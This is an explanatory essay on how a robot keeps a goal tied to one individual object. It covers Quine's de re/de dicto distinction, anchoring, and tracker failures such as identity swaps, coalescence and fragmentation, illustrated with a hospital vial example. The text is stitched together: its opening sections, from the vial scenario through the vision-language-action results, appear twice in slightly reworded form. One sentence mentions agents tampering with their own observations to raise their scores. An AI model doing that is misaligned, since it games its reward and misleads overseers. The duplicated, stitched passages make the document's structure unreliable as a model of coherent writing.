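# Keeping goals tied to the right individual objects across time

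## Goals about one particular object

Some goals concern one individual thing, and nothing that happens to a similar thing can satisfy them. Suppose a nurse tells a hospital robot to bring one patient's vial from a tray to the bedside, and a second vial next to it looks the same but has different contents. If the robot brings the second vial, it has failed. Any agent with a goal of this sort has to keep the goal tied to the right object while things move, pass behind one another and come back into view. The tie is indirect, because the robot stores an internal name for the vial and an estimate of its location, and acts on whatever object that name currently stands for. Engineers who track aircraft, pedestrians and living cells have worked out in detail how such names stop referring to the right objects. Philosophers have asked what makes a wish concern one particular thing.

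### This vial or any such vial

"Bring this patient's vial" states a goal about a particular object: only what happens to that one vial can satisfy it. "Bring an empty vial", from a nurse who needs something to draw blood into, states a goal about a kind, and any object that fits the description will do. Ordinary sentences often leave it open which of the two a speaker means. Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, brought this out with a sailing boat. "I want a sloop" can mean that there is a certain sloop I want. It can also express a wish for what he called "mere relief from slooplessness", which any sloop would bring. If ∃x stands for "there is an x such that", the difference comes down to where the ∃x goes:

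$$\exists x\,(x \text{ is a sloop, and I wish that I have } x)$$

$$\text{I wish that } \exists x\,(x \text{ is a sloop, and I have } x)$$

Quine distinguished two senses of wishing for a sloop. In the relational sense, the quantifier ∃x ("there is an x") stands outside the wish, and the wish is about one particular boat. The notional sense puts ∃x inside the wish, which is then about no particular boat and could exist even in a world without sloops.

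Philosophers now usually speak of *de re* attitudes (about the thing) and *de dicto* attitudes (about what a description says). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* notes that people have used the terms differently, and separates three conceptions. On the most useful one here, a report of an attitude is *de re* if it stays true whichever correct name or description of the object one puts into it. Say the patient's vial stands in the left slot of the tray. Read *de re*, "deliver the vial in the left slot" concerns that vial, and "deliver the vial filled at nine" would state the same goal if that is the same vial. Read *de dicto*, it concerns whichever vial occupies the left slot. Both readings call for the same delivery until someone rearranges the tray, and then they call for different ones. The encyclopedia also applies the distinction to sentences about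 time. "The shortest spy was not a spy" is absurd on one reading and true on the other, since the person who is now the shortest spy was presumably not always a spy.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Transitive Verbs* tests a sentence by adding "but no particular one" and checking whether it still makes sense. Oedipus can seek a member of his family, but no particular one. The phrase doesn't work with "embrace", because he has to embrace a particular person. Similarly, a robot can be ordered to fetch a vial, but no particular one, yet it has to close its gripper on an individual vial. So even a goal about a kind of object requires some tracking during the few seconds of the reach. If the robot loses its vial in that time, it can start again with another, which it could not do if its goal were about that particular vial.

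In robotics, *High-Quality Tabletop Rearrangement with Overhand Grasps* (2017) draws a similar distinction, calling a rearrangement task "unlabeled" if the objects are interchangeable and "labeled" if they are not. *Tabletop Object Rearrangement* (2024) explains that the unlabeled version is intuitively easier because object 5, for example, may go to the place meant for object 6. With *n* objects and *n* places, any of the *n*! ways of filling the places completes an unlabeled task, but only one completes a labeled task.

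Current robot controllers tend to go for any object of the right kind, even when the instruction names a particular one. Lee, Mo and Han (2025), in *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting*, worked with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Such a model treats "my cup" as "a cup". On a real tabletop, with the user's object among two look-alikes, the unaided model selected the right one in 30 percent of trials, about what random choice among three would give. Adding a verbal description or a learned word for the object raised this only to between 40 and 45 percent. With a few reference photographs of the object and a method for keeping track of it, the model selected the right one in 80 percent of trials.

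## Goals about one particular object

Some goals concern one particular object, and nothing that happens to a similar object can satisfy them. Suppose a nurse tells a hospital robot to bring one patient's vial from a tray to the bedside. Next to it is a second vial that looks the same but has different contents. If the robot brings the second vial, it has failed. Any agent with a goal of this sort has to keep the goal tied to the right object while things move, pass behind one another and come back into view. The robot does this indirectly. It stores an internal name for the vial and an estimate of where the vial is, and it acts on whatever object that name currently refers to. Engineers who track aircraft, pedestrians and living cells have worked out in detail how such names stop referring to the right objects. Philosophers have asked what it means for a wish to concern one particular thing.

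### This vial or any such vial

"Bring this patient's vial" states a goal about a particular object: only what happens to that one vial can satisfy it. "Bring an empty vial", from a nurse who needs something to draw blood into, states a goal about a kind, and any object that fits the description will do. Ordinary sentences often leave it open which of the two a speaker means. Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, brought this out with a sailing boat. "I want a sloop" can mean that there is a certain sloop I want. It can also express a wish for what he called "mere relief from slooplessness", which any sloop would bring. If ∃x stands for "there is an x such that", the difference comes down to where the ∃x goes:

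$$\exists x\,(x \text{ is a sloop, and I wish that I have } x)$$

$$\text{I wish that } \exists x\,(x \text{ is a sloop, and I have } x)$$

A wish for a boat is for one particular boat if ∃x is outside the wish, and for no boat in particular if ∃x is inside it. Quine called the first sense relational and the second notional.

Philosophers now usually distinguish *de re* attitudes (about the thing) from *de dicto* attitudes (about what is said). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* notes that people have used the terms differently, and separates three conceptions. On the conception most useful here, a report of an attitude is *de re* if it stays true whichever correct name or description of the object it uses. Suppose the patient's vial is in the left slot of a tray. The instruction "deliver the vial in the left slot", read *de re*, concerns that vial,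 and "deliver the vial filled at nine" states the same goal if that is the same vial. The first instruction, read *de dicto*, concerns whichever vial is in the left slot. Both readings require the same delivery until someone rearranges the tray. The encyclopedia describes a similar ambiguity in sentences about time. "The shortest spy was not a spy" is absurd on one reading but true on the other, because the person who is now the shortest spy was surely not a spy at birth.

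The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Transitive Verbs* tests whether a sentence requires a particular object by adding "but no particular one" and checking whether it still makes sense. Oedipus can seek a member of his family, but no particular one, whereas anyone he embraces must be a particular person. Similarly, a robot can have an order for a vial, but no particular one, yet its gripper has to close on an individual vial. So even a goal about a kind of object requires tracking one individual for the few seconds of the reach. If the robot loses that vial while reaching, it can start again with another, which a goal about a particular object does not allow.

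Robotics has a similar distinction. *High-Quality Tabletop Rearrangement with Overhand Grasps* (2017) calls a rearrangement task "labeled" if the objects are unique and not interchangeable, and "unlabeled" otherwise. *Tabletop Object Rearrangement* (2024) explains that the unlabeled version is intuitively easier because object 5 may go to the place meant for object 6. With *n* objects and *n* places, any of the *n*! ways of filling the places is acceptable in an unlabeled task, but only one is acceptable in a labeled task.

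Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements, typically treat "my cup" as "a cup". *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (Lee, Mo and Han, 2025) tested this on a real tabletop, with the user's object beside two look-alikes. Without help, the model picked the right object in 30 percent of trials, about what it would get by choosing at random. Text-based aids raised this to between 40 and 45 percent. Reference photographs, together with software to track the matching object, raised it to 80 percent.

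### What a swap costs

A utility function assigns each state of the world a number for how good that state is. Let *s* be a state, and let σ(*s*) be the state that results when the two vials trade places and everything else stays put. The function is symmetric in the two vials if

$$U(\sigma(s)) = U(s) \quad \text{for every } s.$$

| Goal | Patient's vial at the bedside, look-alike on the tray | Look-alike at the bedside, patient's vial on the tray | Lost in the swap |
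|---|---|---|---|
| Some vial of this appearance at the bedside | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| This patient's vial at the bedside | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A robot whose goal is about appearance loses nothing by confusing the vials, however often it does so, but one that must bring this patient's vial loses the whole payoff if it confuses them once. If the look-alike's contents would harm the patient, the 0 in the table should be a large negative number.

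Failing the symmetry test shows that some difference between the two objects matters, but not that the goal is about a particular object. "Bring a vial of insulin" states a goal about a kind, yet if only one of the two vials holds insulin, swapping them changes the payoff. The cases separate if both vials are filled from the same bottle. The insulin goal is then symmetric, while a goal to preserve the vial that a court has named as evidence is not. Whether a goal depends on hidden contents or on the individual vial, a robot that sees only glass and caps cannot tell the vials apart by looking, and has to rely on having followed the right one.

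Tracking engineers found the same asymmetry when scoring their systems. *Labelled OSPA metric for fixed and known number of targets* (García-Fernández, Morelande and Grajal, 2014) gives an example with three objects on a line, at −10, 0 and 10. One estimate puts object 1 at −10.1, object 2 at 0.1 and object 3 at 10.1. A second gives the same positions but swaps the names of objects 1 and 2, and a third gets all three names wrong. The standard score, called OSPA (optimal sub-pattern assignment), ignores names, so all three estimates have an error of 0.1. The labelled version adds a penalty α² to the squared distance for every pair of true and estimated positions whose names disagree. It uses the pairing with the smallest total and takes the square root of the average. At α = 1, the errors are 0.1, about 0.82 and about 1.0. At α = 0, the labelled score is the same as the standard one.

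García-Fernández and colleagues use their score to evaluate trackers and don't apply it to goals, but it extends to them easily. The weight α then represents how much it matters which object is which. A symmetric utility function corresponds to α = 0. For an agent with such a function, a tracker that gets every position right is good enough, even if it gets every name wrong.

### From the vial to its label

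Quine's paper also contains a case that shows why an agent's link to an object is always indirect. A man named Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat under suspicious circumstances, and takes him for a spy. Ralph also knows of a gray-haired pillar of the community, whom he once saw at the beach, and is sure that he is no spy. Both are the same man, Ortcutt, so Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy under one description but not under the other. Quine proposed to treat such beliefs as a relation among three things: a believer, an object and an attribute. On that analysis, Ralph believes of Ortcutt both that he is a spy and that he is not, without contradicting himself. Philosophers still dispute the analysis. The same problem can arise in machines. A robot with two entries for one vial can record "this is the patient's" in one and "this is not the patient's" in the other without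 creating a contradiction in its records.

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) builds this indirectness into the design of artificial agents. To stop agents from tampering with their own observations to raise their scores, it proposes computing utility from a learned model of the environment. As an example, Hibbard judged his dogs to be reasonably happy while they were out of sight, based on his mental model of where they were. In such a design, the goal starts as a specification that the agent has to match to a structure in its model, and Hibbard's list of possible structures includes specific humans. The specification may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. How a specification comes to pick out the right structure is a hard question known as the pointers problem. In the hospital, the robot therefore evaluates an entry in its model while the patient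 receives a physical vial, and the two correspond only as long as the entry keeps tracking that vial.

To deliver the right vial, the robot must bind the goal to an entry, maintain that entry as objects move, and read it when it is time to act. If each step independently succeeds 95 percent of the time, the robot delivers the right vial about 86 percent of the time.

Roboticists call much of this *anchoring*, which *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data* defines as creating and maintaining the correspondence between symbols and percepts of the same physical objects. In *Have another look*, Broxvall, Coradeschi and colleagues describe its use on a robot that searches a burnt building for dangerous gas bottles. The planner issues a command to go near "b1", described as a tall green gas bottle. The Find routine looks for an image region that fits the description and ties "b1" to it. Track updates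 the bottle's position as the robot drives, and Reacquire restores the link after something has blocked the view. The steering routine then guides the robot toward the stored position.

If several objects match "a red cup" perfectly, the robot can pick any of them, but if several match "the cup that I have seen before", binding fails. Broxvall and colleagues point out that more looking will not help in the second case, because the robot already sees everything the description mentions. Somebody has to make the description more precise. Even a description that is true of exactly one object can be useless for finding it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Sally, who has worked out on general grounds that exactly one person is at Disneyland, with Brenda, who has watched that person from her hotel room. Some philosophers hold that Sally's reasoning is enough for a thought about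 the individual, but it would not be enough for a robot. A robot cannot work out where to reach from "the one vial in this ward that belongs to the patient" alone, but if it watched the nurse set the vial down, it can start at that spot.

A goal's link to its object has to be maintained because an individual can change its properties and remain the same individual, and its properties at a given moment do not always distinguish it from others, as *A study in the cognition of individuals' identity* (Bullot and Rysiew, 2007) points out. (What counts as the same vial after someone refills or rebuilds it is a separate question.) People are worse at keeping track of individuals than they suppose. Bullot and Rysiew cite an experiment by Simons and Levin in which one experimenter secretly replaced another in the middle of a conversation with a pedestrian, and only half of the pedestrians noticed.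 *The Dynamic Anchoring Agent*, by Yi, Günther and Hertzberg, notes that when two identical-looking objects trade places, perceptual information alone may not be enough to tell which is which. Their system therefore also uses knowledge of the scene, such as which container holds which cup.

The method that took Lee and colleagues from 30 to 80 percent uses all three steps. At the start of a run, the software compares about five photographs of the user's object with the candidates in view and binds the goal to the best match. A video tracker then follows that object's outline from frame to frame, because choosing again in every frame would make the target jump between look-alikes. In the reading step, the software tints the object in the camera image and rewrites "my cup" as "the red cup" so that the unmodified controller can act on it. In just over half of the failed real-world runs, the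 reading went wrong because separate cameras had locked onto different objects of the same category, which gave the arm conflicting targets for the same name.

### What can go wrong with a name

A tracker gets all its information from *sightings*, each a single detection at one moment. A sighting might be a patch of the image that looks like a vial, with nothing to indicate which vial it is. Some sightings are false. For example, a reflection in a steel tray can be detected as a vial, and the robot may reach for it.

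A *track* is the system's running estimate of one object's position and other properties, which it builds from sightings it judges to be of the same object. If the track stops updating while a nurse moves the tray, the robot reaches for where the vial used to be.

A *label* is the identifier attached to a track. Each object has a unique label that stays fixed over time. In *Multiple Object Tracking in Unknown Backgrounds with Labeled Random Finite Sets* (2017), a label is a pair of numbers giving the time the object appeared and an index that distinguishes it from others that appeared at the same time. That paper defines an object's trajectory as all the states with the same label, as does *An Overview of Multi-Object Estimation via Labeled Random Finite Set* (2024). The label doesn't describe a vial's glass, cap or contents, so if the goal is "deliver the object with label (0, 1)", the robot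 will deliver whatever the track with that label is following, even if that is the wrong vial.

A *posterior probability* is the probability of a claim after the system takes its sightings into account. Suppose the posterior probability is 0.55 that label (0, 1) is on the patient's vial and 0.45 that it is on the look-alike. If these probabilities are accurate, a robot that acts on the more likely answer will bring the wrong vial in about 45 of 100 such cases.

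Two errors concern the labels themselves. *Multi-Target Tracking with Time-Varying Clutter Rate and Detection Profile* (2015), a paper on tracking cells under a microscope, notes that the standard OSPA score misses both. In an *identity swap*, two tracks keep their labels but exchange the objects they follow, typically when the objects cross. The robot then delivers the look-alike, even though every position estimate is accurate, and its records show no sign of the error. In *fragmentation*, a track breaks off and the system starts a new one, with a new label, for the same object. The goal still refers to the old label, so the robot reports the vial missing even though the vial is in plain view on the tray.

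## How a tracker matches sightings to objects, and how labels get swapped

An identity swap begins in *data association*, the step in which a tracker decides which existing track each new sighting belongs to. Sightings come without labels, so the tracker assigns them by comparing each new sighting with the vials' predicted positions. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, call data association the most fragile component of many robots' mapping systems, since a single wrong match can distort the whole map. A wrong match between two look-alike vials does less visible damage because it leaves the positions correct.

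### One cycle of tracking

For each new frame, a tracker first predicts where each object should be, usually by assuming that it has kept its velocity. Khosravi, Ventura and Basiri (2026), in *Unsupervised LiDAR-Based Multi-UAV Detection and Tracking Under Extreme Sparsity*, track small drones with a laser scanner. For each drone, they combine three predictions, one each for hovering, cruising and evasive flight, and give the most weight to whichever has been fitting best.

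The tracker then rules out implausible pairings. Each track has a *gate*, a region around the predicted position, and the tracker considers only the sightings inside it. For an object that moves along a line, with predicted position *ẑ*, a sighting at *z* passes the gate if

$$\frac{(z-\hat z)^2}{\sigma^2} \le \gamma$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the difference between predicted and sighted positions, which comes from errors in both the prediction and the sensor. With γ = 6.63, the gate accepts 99 percent of the sightings that come from the object. Khosravi and colleagues widen the gate for a track that has gone some time without a sighting, so that a drone that reappears can rejoin its old track.

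Suppose the tracker follows the two vials by their positions across the camera image. It predicts the patient's vial at 0 and the look-alike at 1, σ is 0.5, and sightings arrive at 0.45 and 0.60. Each gate extends about 1.29 to either side, so both sightings are inside both gates, while a reflection at 3 would be outside both. If each vial produces exactly one sighting, there are two possible pairings. The uncrossed pairing matches the patient's vial to 0.45 and the look-alike to 0.60, and the crossed pairing swaps them.

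To score a pairing, the tracker adds up the squared distances between predictions and sightings. The sum is 0.45² + 0.40² = 0.3625 for the uncrossed pairing and 0.60² + 0.55² = 0.6625 for the crossed one. With normally distributed errors, the ratio of their likelihoods is

$$\frac{L_{\text{uncrossed}}}{L_{\text{crossed}}} = \exp\!\left(\frac{0.6625-0.3625}{2\times 0.5^2}\right) = e^{0.6} \approx 1.8$$

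If nothing else favours either pairing, the uncrossed one has a probability of about 0.65. For predictions *a* < *b* and sightings *y* < *z*, the same calculation gives a general formula:

$$\frac{L_{\text{uncrossed}}}{L_{\text{crossed}}} = \exp\!\left(\frac{(b-a)(z-y)}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

On a line, then, the pairing that keeps the predicted order always fits the positions better. Its advantage shrinks as the two predictions, or the two sightings, get closer together, and it disappears when they coincide.

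The simplest trackers take the best pairing and discard the other. With *n* tracks and *n* sightings there are *n*! complete pairings, but a standard algorithm, the Hungarian method, finds the best without listing them all. It returns an answer however narrow the margin. Stadler and Beyerer, in *Modelling Ambiguous Assignments for Multi-Person Tracking in Crowds*, built a tracker that looks for near-ties, and their worked example contains one between two tracks and two detections. The four distances lie between 0.29 and 0.37, on a scale from 0 for perfect overlap to 1 for none. Because there are as many detections as tracks, the tracker does not treat the case as ambiguous, and the Hungarian method picks the pairing with a total distance of 0.60 over the one with a total of 0.71. Special handling starts only when the numbers of tracks and detections differ, for example when one detection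 covers parts of two people and the tracker discards it. If two look-alike vials had one sighting each, the tracker would therefore assign the sightings without any warning.

Finally, the tracker moves each track from its predicted position a fraction *K* of the way to its sighting. *K*, the *gain*, is large when the sensor is precise compared with the prediction. With a gain of one half and the uncrossed pairing, the track of the patient's vial moves from 0 to 0.225, and the other track moves from 1 to 0.80. The next predictions start from these estimates, so a wrong match in this frame makes the same wrong match more likely in the next.

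### Averaging over the pairings

A tracker that commits to the uncrossed pairing discards the information that the crossed one had a 35 percent chance of being right. Engineers have two classical ways to keep that information. *The probabilistic data association filter* (Bar-Shalom, Daum and Huang, 2009) distinguishes "soft" decisions, which average over the possibilities, from "hard" ones, which select the single best hypothesis.

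*Joint probabilistic data association*, or JPDA, makes soft decisions. For each track *i* and sighting *j*, it computes the probability β<sub>ij</sub> that the sighting came from that track's object, along with a probability β<sub>i0</sub> that the sensor missed the object. It does this by going through all the complete pairings in which no sighting belongs to two tracks, and adding up the probabilities of those that match *i* with *j*. For each track, the probabilities sum to 1. The track then moves toward a weighted average of the sightings:

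$$x_i = \hat z_i + K\sum_{j\ge 1} \beta_{ij}\,(z_j-\hat z_i)$$

The tracker also increases its stated uncertainty about the position, because it may have mixed in another object's sighting. *State Estimation* (2026) points out that a track can draw on several sightings in this way, and that several tracks can share the same sighting.

In the example, the averaged sighting for the patient's vial is 0.65 × 0.45 + 0.35 × 0.60, or about 0.50. For the look-alike it is about 0.55. The sightings were 0.15 apart, but the averages are about 0.04 apart when calculated with unrounded probabilities. If the tracker moves each track all the way to its averaged sighting (a gain of 1), the gap between the tracks shrinks from 0.15 to about 0.04 in one step. If the uncrossed pairing has probability *p*, averaging multiplies the gap between the sightings by 2*p* − 1, which is zero when the two pairings are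 equally likely.

A lower gain slows this down. With a gain of one half, averaging leaves the tracks 0.52 apart, compared with 0.575 for the hard choice. But the loss recurs in every doubtful frame, and as the tracks get closer, the pairings become harder to tell apart and *p* falls toward one half. The tracks can end up on top of each other, an error called *track coalescence*. *Track Coalescence and Repulsion in Multitarget Tracking* (Kropfreiter, Meyer and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme case, with sightings at −1 and 1 and nothing to indicate which belongs to which track. JPDA then puts both tracks at 0, where there is no object.

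JPDA also loses the connection between the two tracks, because once it has the probabilities for each track, it treats their matches as independent. In the example, this gives a probability of about 0.46 that both tracks took the same sighting, which the tracker had assumed was impossible. JPDA no longer records that if one track is on the patient's vial, the other must be on the look-alike.

Kropfreiter and colleagues write only about tracks, but coalescence also affects goals tied to those tracks. After coalescence, the label bound to the nurse's order refers to a point between two vials. A gripper sent there may close on either vial or on nothing. When the vials move apart again, the two tracks have almost the same history, so which label goes with which vial depends almost entirely on noise.

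### Keeping several histories

*Multiple hypothesis tracking* (MHT) avoids averaging by keeping several complete histories of which object was where. In one common form, each track is a tree that branches whenever more than one sighting could continue it. Each path from the root to a leaf is one possible history of one object. The tracker picks one leaf from each tree so that no two tracks use the same sighting, and looks for the most probable combination given all the sightings so far.

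*The Identity Management Problem*, a survey by Guibas, describes this as "deferred logic". In the vial example, MHT keeps the uncrossed history with probability 0.65 and the crossed one with 0.35. Suppose the crossed history fits the next few frames four times as well, perhaps because the vials keep moving in the directions it implies. Its probability rises to 0.35 × 4 / (0.35 × 4 + 0.65), or about 0.68, and the tracker changes its answer, including for the earlier frame. JPDA has already blended the two possibilities into one estimate per track, and Guibas notes that it cannot correct past wrong associations.

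The number of histories grows rapidly. With two possible pairings per frame, it passes a million after 20 frames. Practical trackers therefore keep only the best few, or make a final decision about each frame once it is a certain number of frames old. The version that Kropfreiter and colleagues tested looked back over five scans. If the evidence for the crossed history arrives later than that, the tracker has already deleted that history. Guibas adds that keeping the *k* best histories works well only if *k* grows exponentially with the number of objects.

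MHT still outputs a single best history at any moment, and this leads to the opposite error from coalescence, in which the estimated tracks of two close objects are farther apart than the objects themselves. Coraluppi, Carthel and colleagues (2009) named this error *track repulsion* in *The track repulsion effect in automatic tracking*.

Repulsion appears even with two objects that stand still. Put them a distance *d* apart on a line, and let each produce one sighting with a noise of standard deviation 1. A tracker that makes a hard choice assigns the right-hand sighting to the right-hand object. Whenever noise has reversed the order of the sightings, this is wrong, and it always pushes the estimates apart, since the object on the right gets the sighting farther to the right. Kropfreiter and colleagues calculate that the estimated distance is on average *d* + 2Δ, with

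$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,e^{-d^2/4} - d\,Q\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

*Q*(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *x*, and *Q*(*d*/√2) is also the probability that the sightings arrive in reverse order, so that the tracker matches both wrongly. Putting in some values gives:

| True distance (in standard deviations of the noise) | Average estimated distance | Probability of a wrong match |
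|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.13 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 2.10 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 3.02 | 0.02 |

Both errors nearly vanish once the objects are three standard deviations apart. Kropfreiter and colleagues note that when objects cross, repulsion tends to make the estimated tracks "bounce" more often than cross. If the objects passed each other but the tracks bounced, each label is now on the other object, which is worse than an inflated distance.

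### Four simulated encounters

Kropfreiter and colleagues compared JPDA, MHT and a newer method called belief propagation in four simulated scenarios, running each 1,000 times for 300 time steps. They simulated a poor sensor that missed each object half of the time, had position errors with a standard deviation of 10 metres, and produced an average of ten false sightings per step across a square 1.5 kilometres wide.

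| Encounter | MHT | JPDA | Belief propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects approach, move side by side 10 metres apart for 100 steps, and separate | Tracks too far apart while the objects are close | Tracks merge, and separate late | Distance close to the true one |
| Two objects start side by side, stay so for 150 steps, and separate | Starts both tracks, but too far apart | Has only one track while the objects are close | Starts both tracks, with the lowest total error |
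| Two objects cross | Repulsion during the crossing | Coalescence after it | Little or no sign of either |
| Six to nine objects meet near a central point and separate | Not tested | Works well up to eight objects, but at nine has a large error that lasts long after they separate | Smaller error at nine objects |

Belief propagation estimates the same association probabilities as JPDA, but does so by passing numbers back and forth between tracks and sightings. A number passed from a track to a sighting measures how well the two fit compared with the track's other options. The number passed back depends on how strongly other tracks compete for that sighting. After several rounds, the numbers settle. Computing time grows slowly with the number of objects. Going from six to nine objects raised the average from 24 to 31 seconds, while the average for JPDA rose from 1.4 seconds to 49 minutes.

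Belief propagation's tracks mostly don't merge, even though it also averages. Kropfreiter and colleagues give two reasons. First, the usual version represents each object's position by a cloud of sample points, which can have two separate clumps, whereas standard JPDA uses a single bell curve. Second, belief propagation exaggerates the probability of the likelier pairing, much as if one raised each probability to a power ρ greater than 1 and rescaled them to sum to 1. With ρ = 2, the 0.65 in the vial example becomes 0.77, and the gap between the averaged sightings is 0.08 instead of 0.04. JPDA corresponds to ρ = 1. As ρ grows without limit, the average approaches MHT's choice of a single pairing.

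To separate the two causes, Kropfreiter and colleagues ran the first encounter with clouds and with bell curves, pairing each with belief propagation and with exact probabilities. Both versions with belief propagation kept the tracks about the right distance apart. Both versions with exact probabilities tended to merge them, though less so with clouds. So most of the improvement came from belief propagation's overconfidence. This overconfidence gives a robot with a goal about one vial two distinct places to reach for, but it also puts the probability that the robot's label is right at 0.77 when the evidence supports only 0.65.

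The comparison also does not show how often the labels were right. Its main score, which is related to the OSPA score, adds up position errors, missed objects and false tracks but ignores labels. The additional measures for the first encounter cover only the distance between the tracks and their distance from the centre line. A tracker could do perfectly on all of these and still have swapped the two labels.

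### When motion alone is enough

Under one condition, a tracker can match look-alike objects by position without any risk of a swap. Let *d* be the farthest that any object moves between two frames, and let Δ now stand for the smallest distance between any two objects. The condition is

$$2d < \Delta$$

or in words, no object moves as far as half the smallest distance between objects. To see why this is enough, take any object in the new frame. It is at most *d* from its own old position. Every other object's old position was at least Δ from that one, and so is at least Δ − *d* from the new position. If 2*d* < Δ, then Δ − *d* is greater than *d*, and the nearest old position is always the object's own. Matching each sighting to the nearest old position therefore gets every name right.

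Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, impose this condition on videos of identical cups that change places. The cups in each pair of consecutive frames can then be matched in only one way, and chaining the matchings shows where each cup ended up. They compare the condition to the signal-processing rule that a signal must be sampled often enough to be reconstructed, and call the failure that results from breaking it "identity aliasing". A filmed wheel can appear to turn backwards for the same reason, because between frames each spoke ends up closer to its neighbour's old position than to its own.

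The condition sets a minimum frame rate. At *f* frames per second, objects moving at speed *v* cover *v*/*f* between frames, so *f* must be greater than 2*v*/Δ. Vials 10 centimetres apart that move at 50 centimetres per second require more than 10 frames per second, or more than 50 if they come within 2 centimetres of each other. Liu and Lee give one frame per second as the minimum for cups that take two seconds to change places, which seems too low. If the cups circle each other at a steady speed, Liu and Lee's condition would require more than 1.5 frames per second. At one frame per second, the frame halfway through the swap shows each cup as far from the other's starting point as from its own.

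The guarantee also assumes that the sensor detects every object, reports no false ones and measures positions exactly. If each measured position can be off by up to *e*, the condition becomes 2*d* + 4*e* < Δ. When one vial passes behind another, the camera can't detect it, and the relevant distance is how far it can move before it reappears.

Swaps become possible as soon as the condition fails. For example, the patient's vial starts at 0 centimetres and the look-alike at 10, and each moves 6 centimetres toward the other before the next frame. They pass each other, so the patient's vial is now at 6 and the look-alike at 4. The tracker gives the patient's label to the look-alike because the sighting at 4 is nearest to the old position of the patient's vial. If each vial had moved only 4 centimetres, the sightings would still have been at 4 and 6, but the match would have been correct. The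 tracker cannot distinguish these cases from the two frames alone.

Predicting motion helps here. If the tracker's motion estimate is already 6 centimetres per frame for each vial, it predicts positions of 6 and 4 and matches the vials correctly. The condition is now that each object strays from its predicted position by less than half the smallest distance between predicted positions. But when two predicted paths cross, that distance falls to zero or close to it, and a small prediction error can cause a swap.

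### Why a swap is silent

Suppose a tracker predicts constant velocity, and the nurse slides the two vials toward each other and then pulls them apart again. All positions are in centimetres, and the sensor is exact:

| Frame | Patient's vial | Look-alike | Track labelled "patient's" | Track labelled "look-alike" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
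| 4 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

After the second frame, the tracker predicts that the patient's vial will be at 6 and the look-alike at 4. The third frame has a sighting at each position, so the tracker matches them with no error. But the vials have slowed down without passing each other, and the sighting at 6 comes from the look-alike. In the fourth frame, the sightings again match the predictions exactly, at 9 and 1. Both tracks are straight lines, and every estimated position has a vial in it. The true paths look less plausible than the false ones because they include a slowdown and a reversal.

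A tracker detects errors by comparing its predictions with sightings, but this doesn't reveal a label swap because the comparison doesn't depend on the labels. After a swap, each track still follows a real object that moves in an ordinary way, so its sightings pass the gate and its stated uncertainty stays small. Guibas writes that when vehicles pass close to each other and then separate, their positions may be clear while their identities are still confused. Only something that differs between the objects, such as a serial number, can reveal the error, and in Guibas's setting such evidence can arrive much less often than position data. Systems that manage identities separately from positions therefore keep a table, called a belief matrix, of the probabilities that each identity belongs to each track.

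Standard scores hardly reflect swaps either. Khosravi and colleagues compared the Hungarian method with JPDA on simulated drones, in four scenarios with three detector settings each. JPDA reduced the average number of swaps per run from 4.4 to 1.6, but it did slightly worse on two standard measures. Its average position error was 0.686 metres, compared with 0.676 for the Hungarian method, and its MOTA (multi-object tracking accuracy, a common score) was 0.570, compared with 0.573.

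MOTA counts swaps, but only at the moment they happen. It adds up false detections, missed objects and swaps, divides by the total number of object positions to estimate, and subtracts the result from 1. A swap in the first minute of an hour-long recording counts as a single error even if the names stay wrong to the end. For two drones over 1,708 frames, the length of the crossing scenario, twelve swaps would lower the score by less than 0.004. For the robot with the nurse's order, an uncorrected swap from an hour ago is as harmful as one from a second ago.

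The pattern of swaps fits the half-separation condition. When the drones stayed more than 5 metres apart, neither method swapped any labels. When they repeatedly crossed at less than 3 metres, the Hungarian method made 10 to 12 swaps per run and JPDA made 5 to 7. When drones disappeared for 3 to 5 seconds at a time, the Hungarian method made 4 to 7 swaps and JPDA made none. So JPDA's averaging swapped fewer labels than the Hungarian method's hard choice in every frame, despite its tendency to merge tracks, but it was still far from reliable when paths crossed repeatedly.

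Khosravi and colleagues had to run this comparison in a simulator because they needed a separate record of each drone's true identity to count the swaps. They tested their detector on real flights, but could not reliably identify each drone from satellite positioning at distances below about 2 metres. The robot at the tray has only its own tracks and no separate record of which object is which.

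## How one object ends up with several tracks

A swap requires two objects, but fragmentation can happen to one object on its own if the sensor misses it for long enough that the tracker deletes its track.

### Starting and deleting tracks

A sighting that fits no existing track may come from a new object or may be false, so trackers wait for more sightings before confirming a new track. Gammelli and colleagues describe a common rule that confirms a track after *M* sightings in the last *N* frames. Suppose a tracker requires sightings in three consecutive frames, and false sightings appear near any given spot in 5 percent of frames. A reflection that starts a track must appear again in both of the next two frames to be confirmed, which has a probability of 0.05², or 0.25 percent. A real vial that the camera misses in 10 percent of frames is confirmed at the first attempt with a probability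 of 0.9², or 81 percent.

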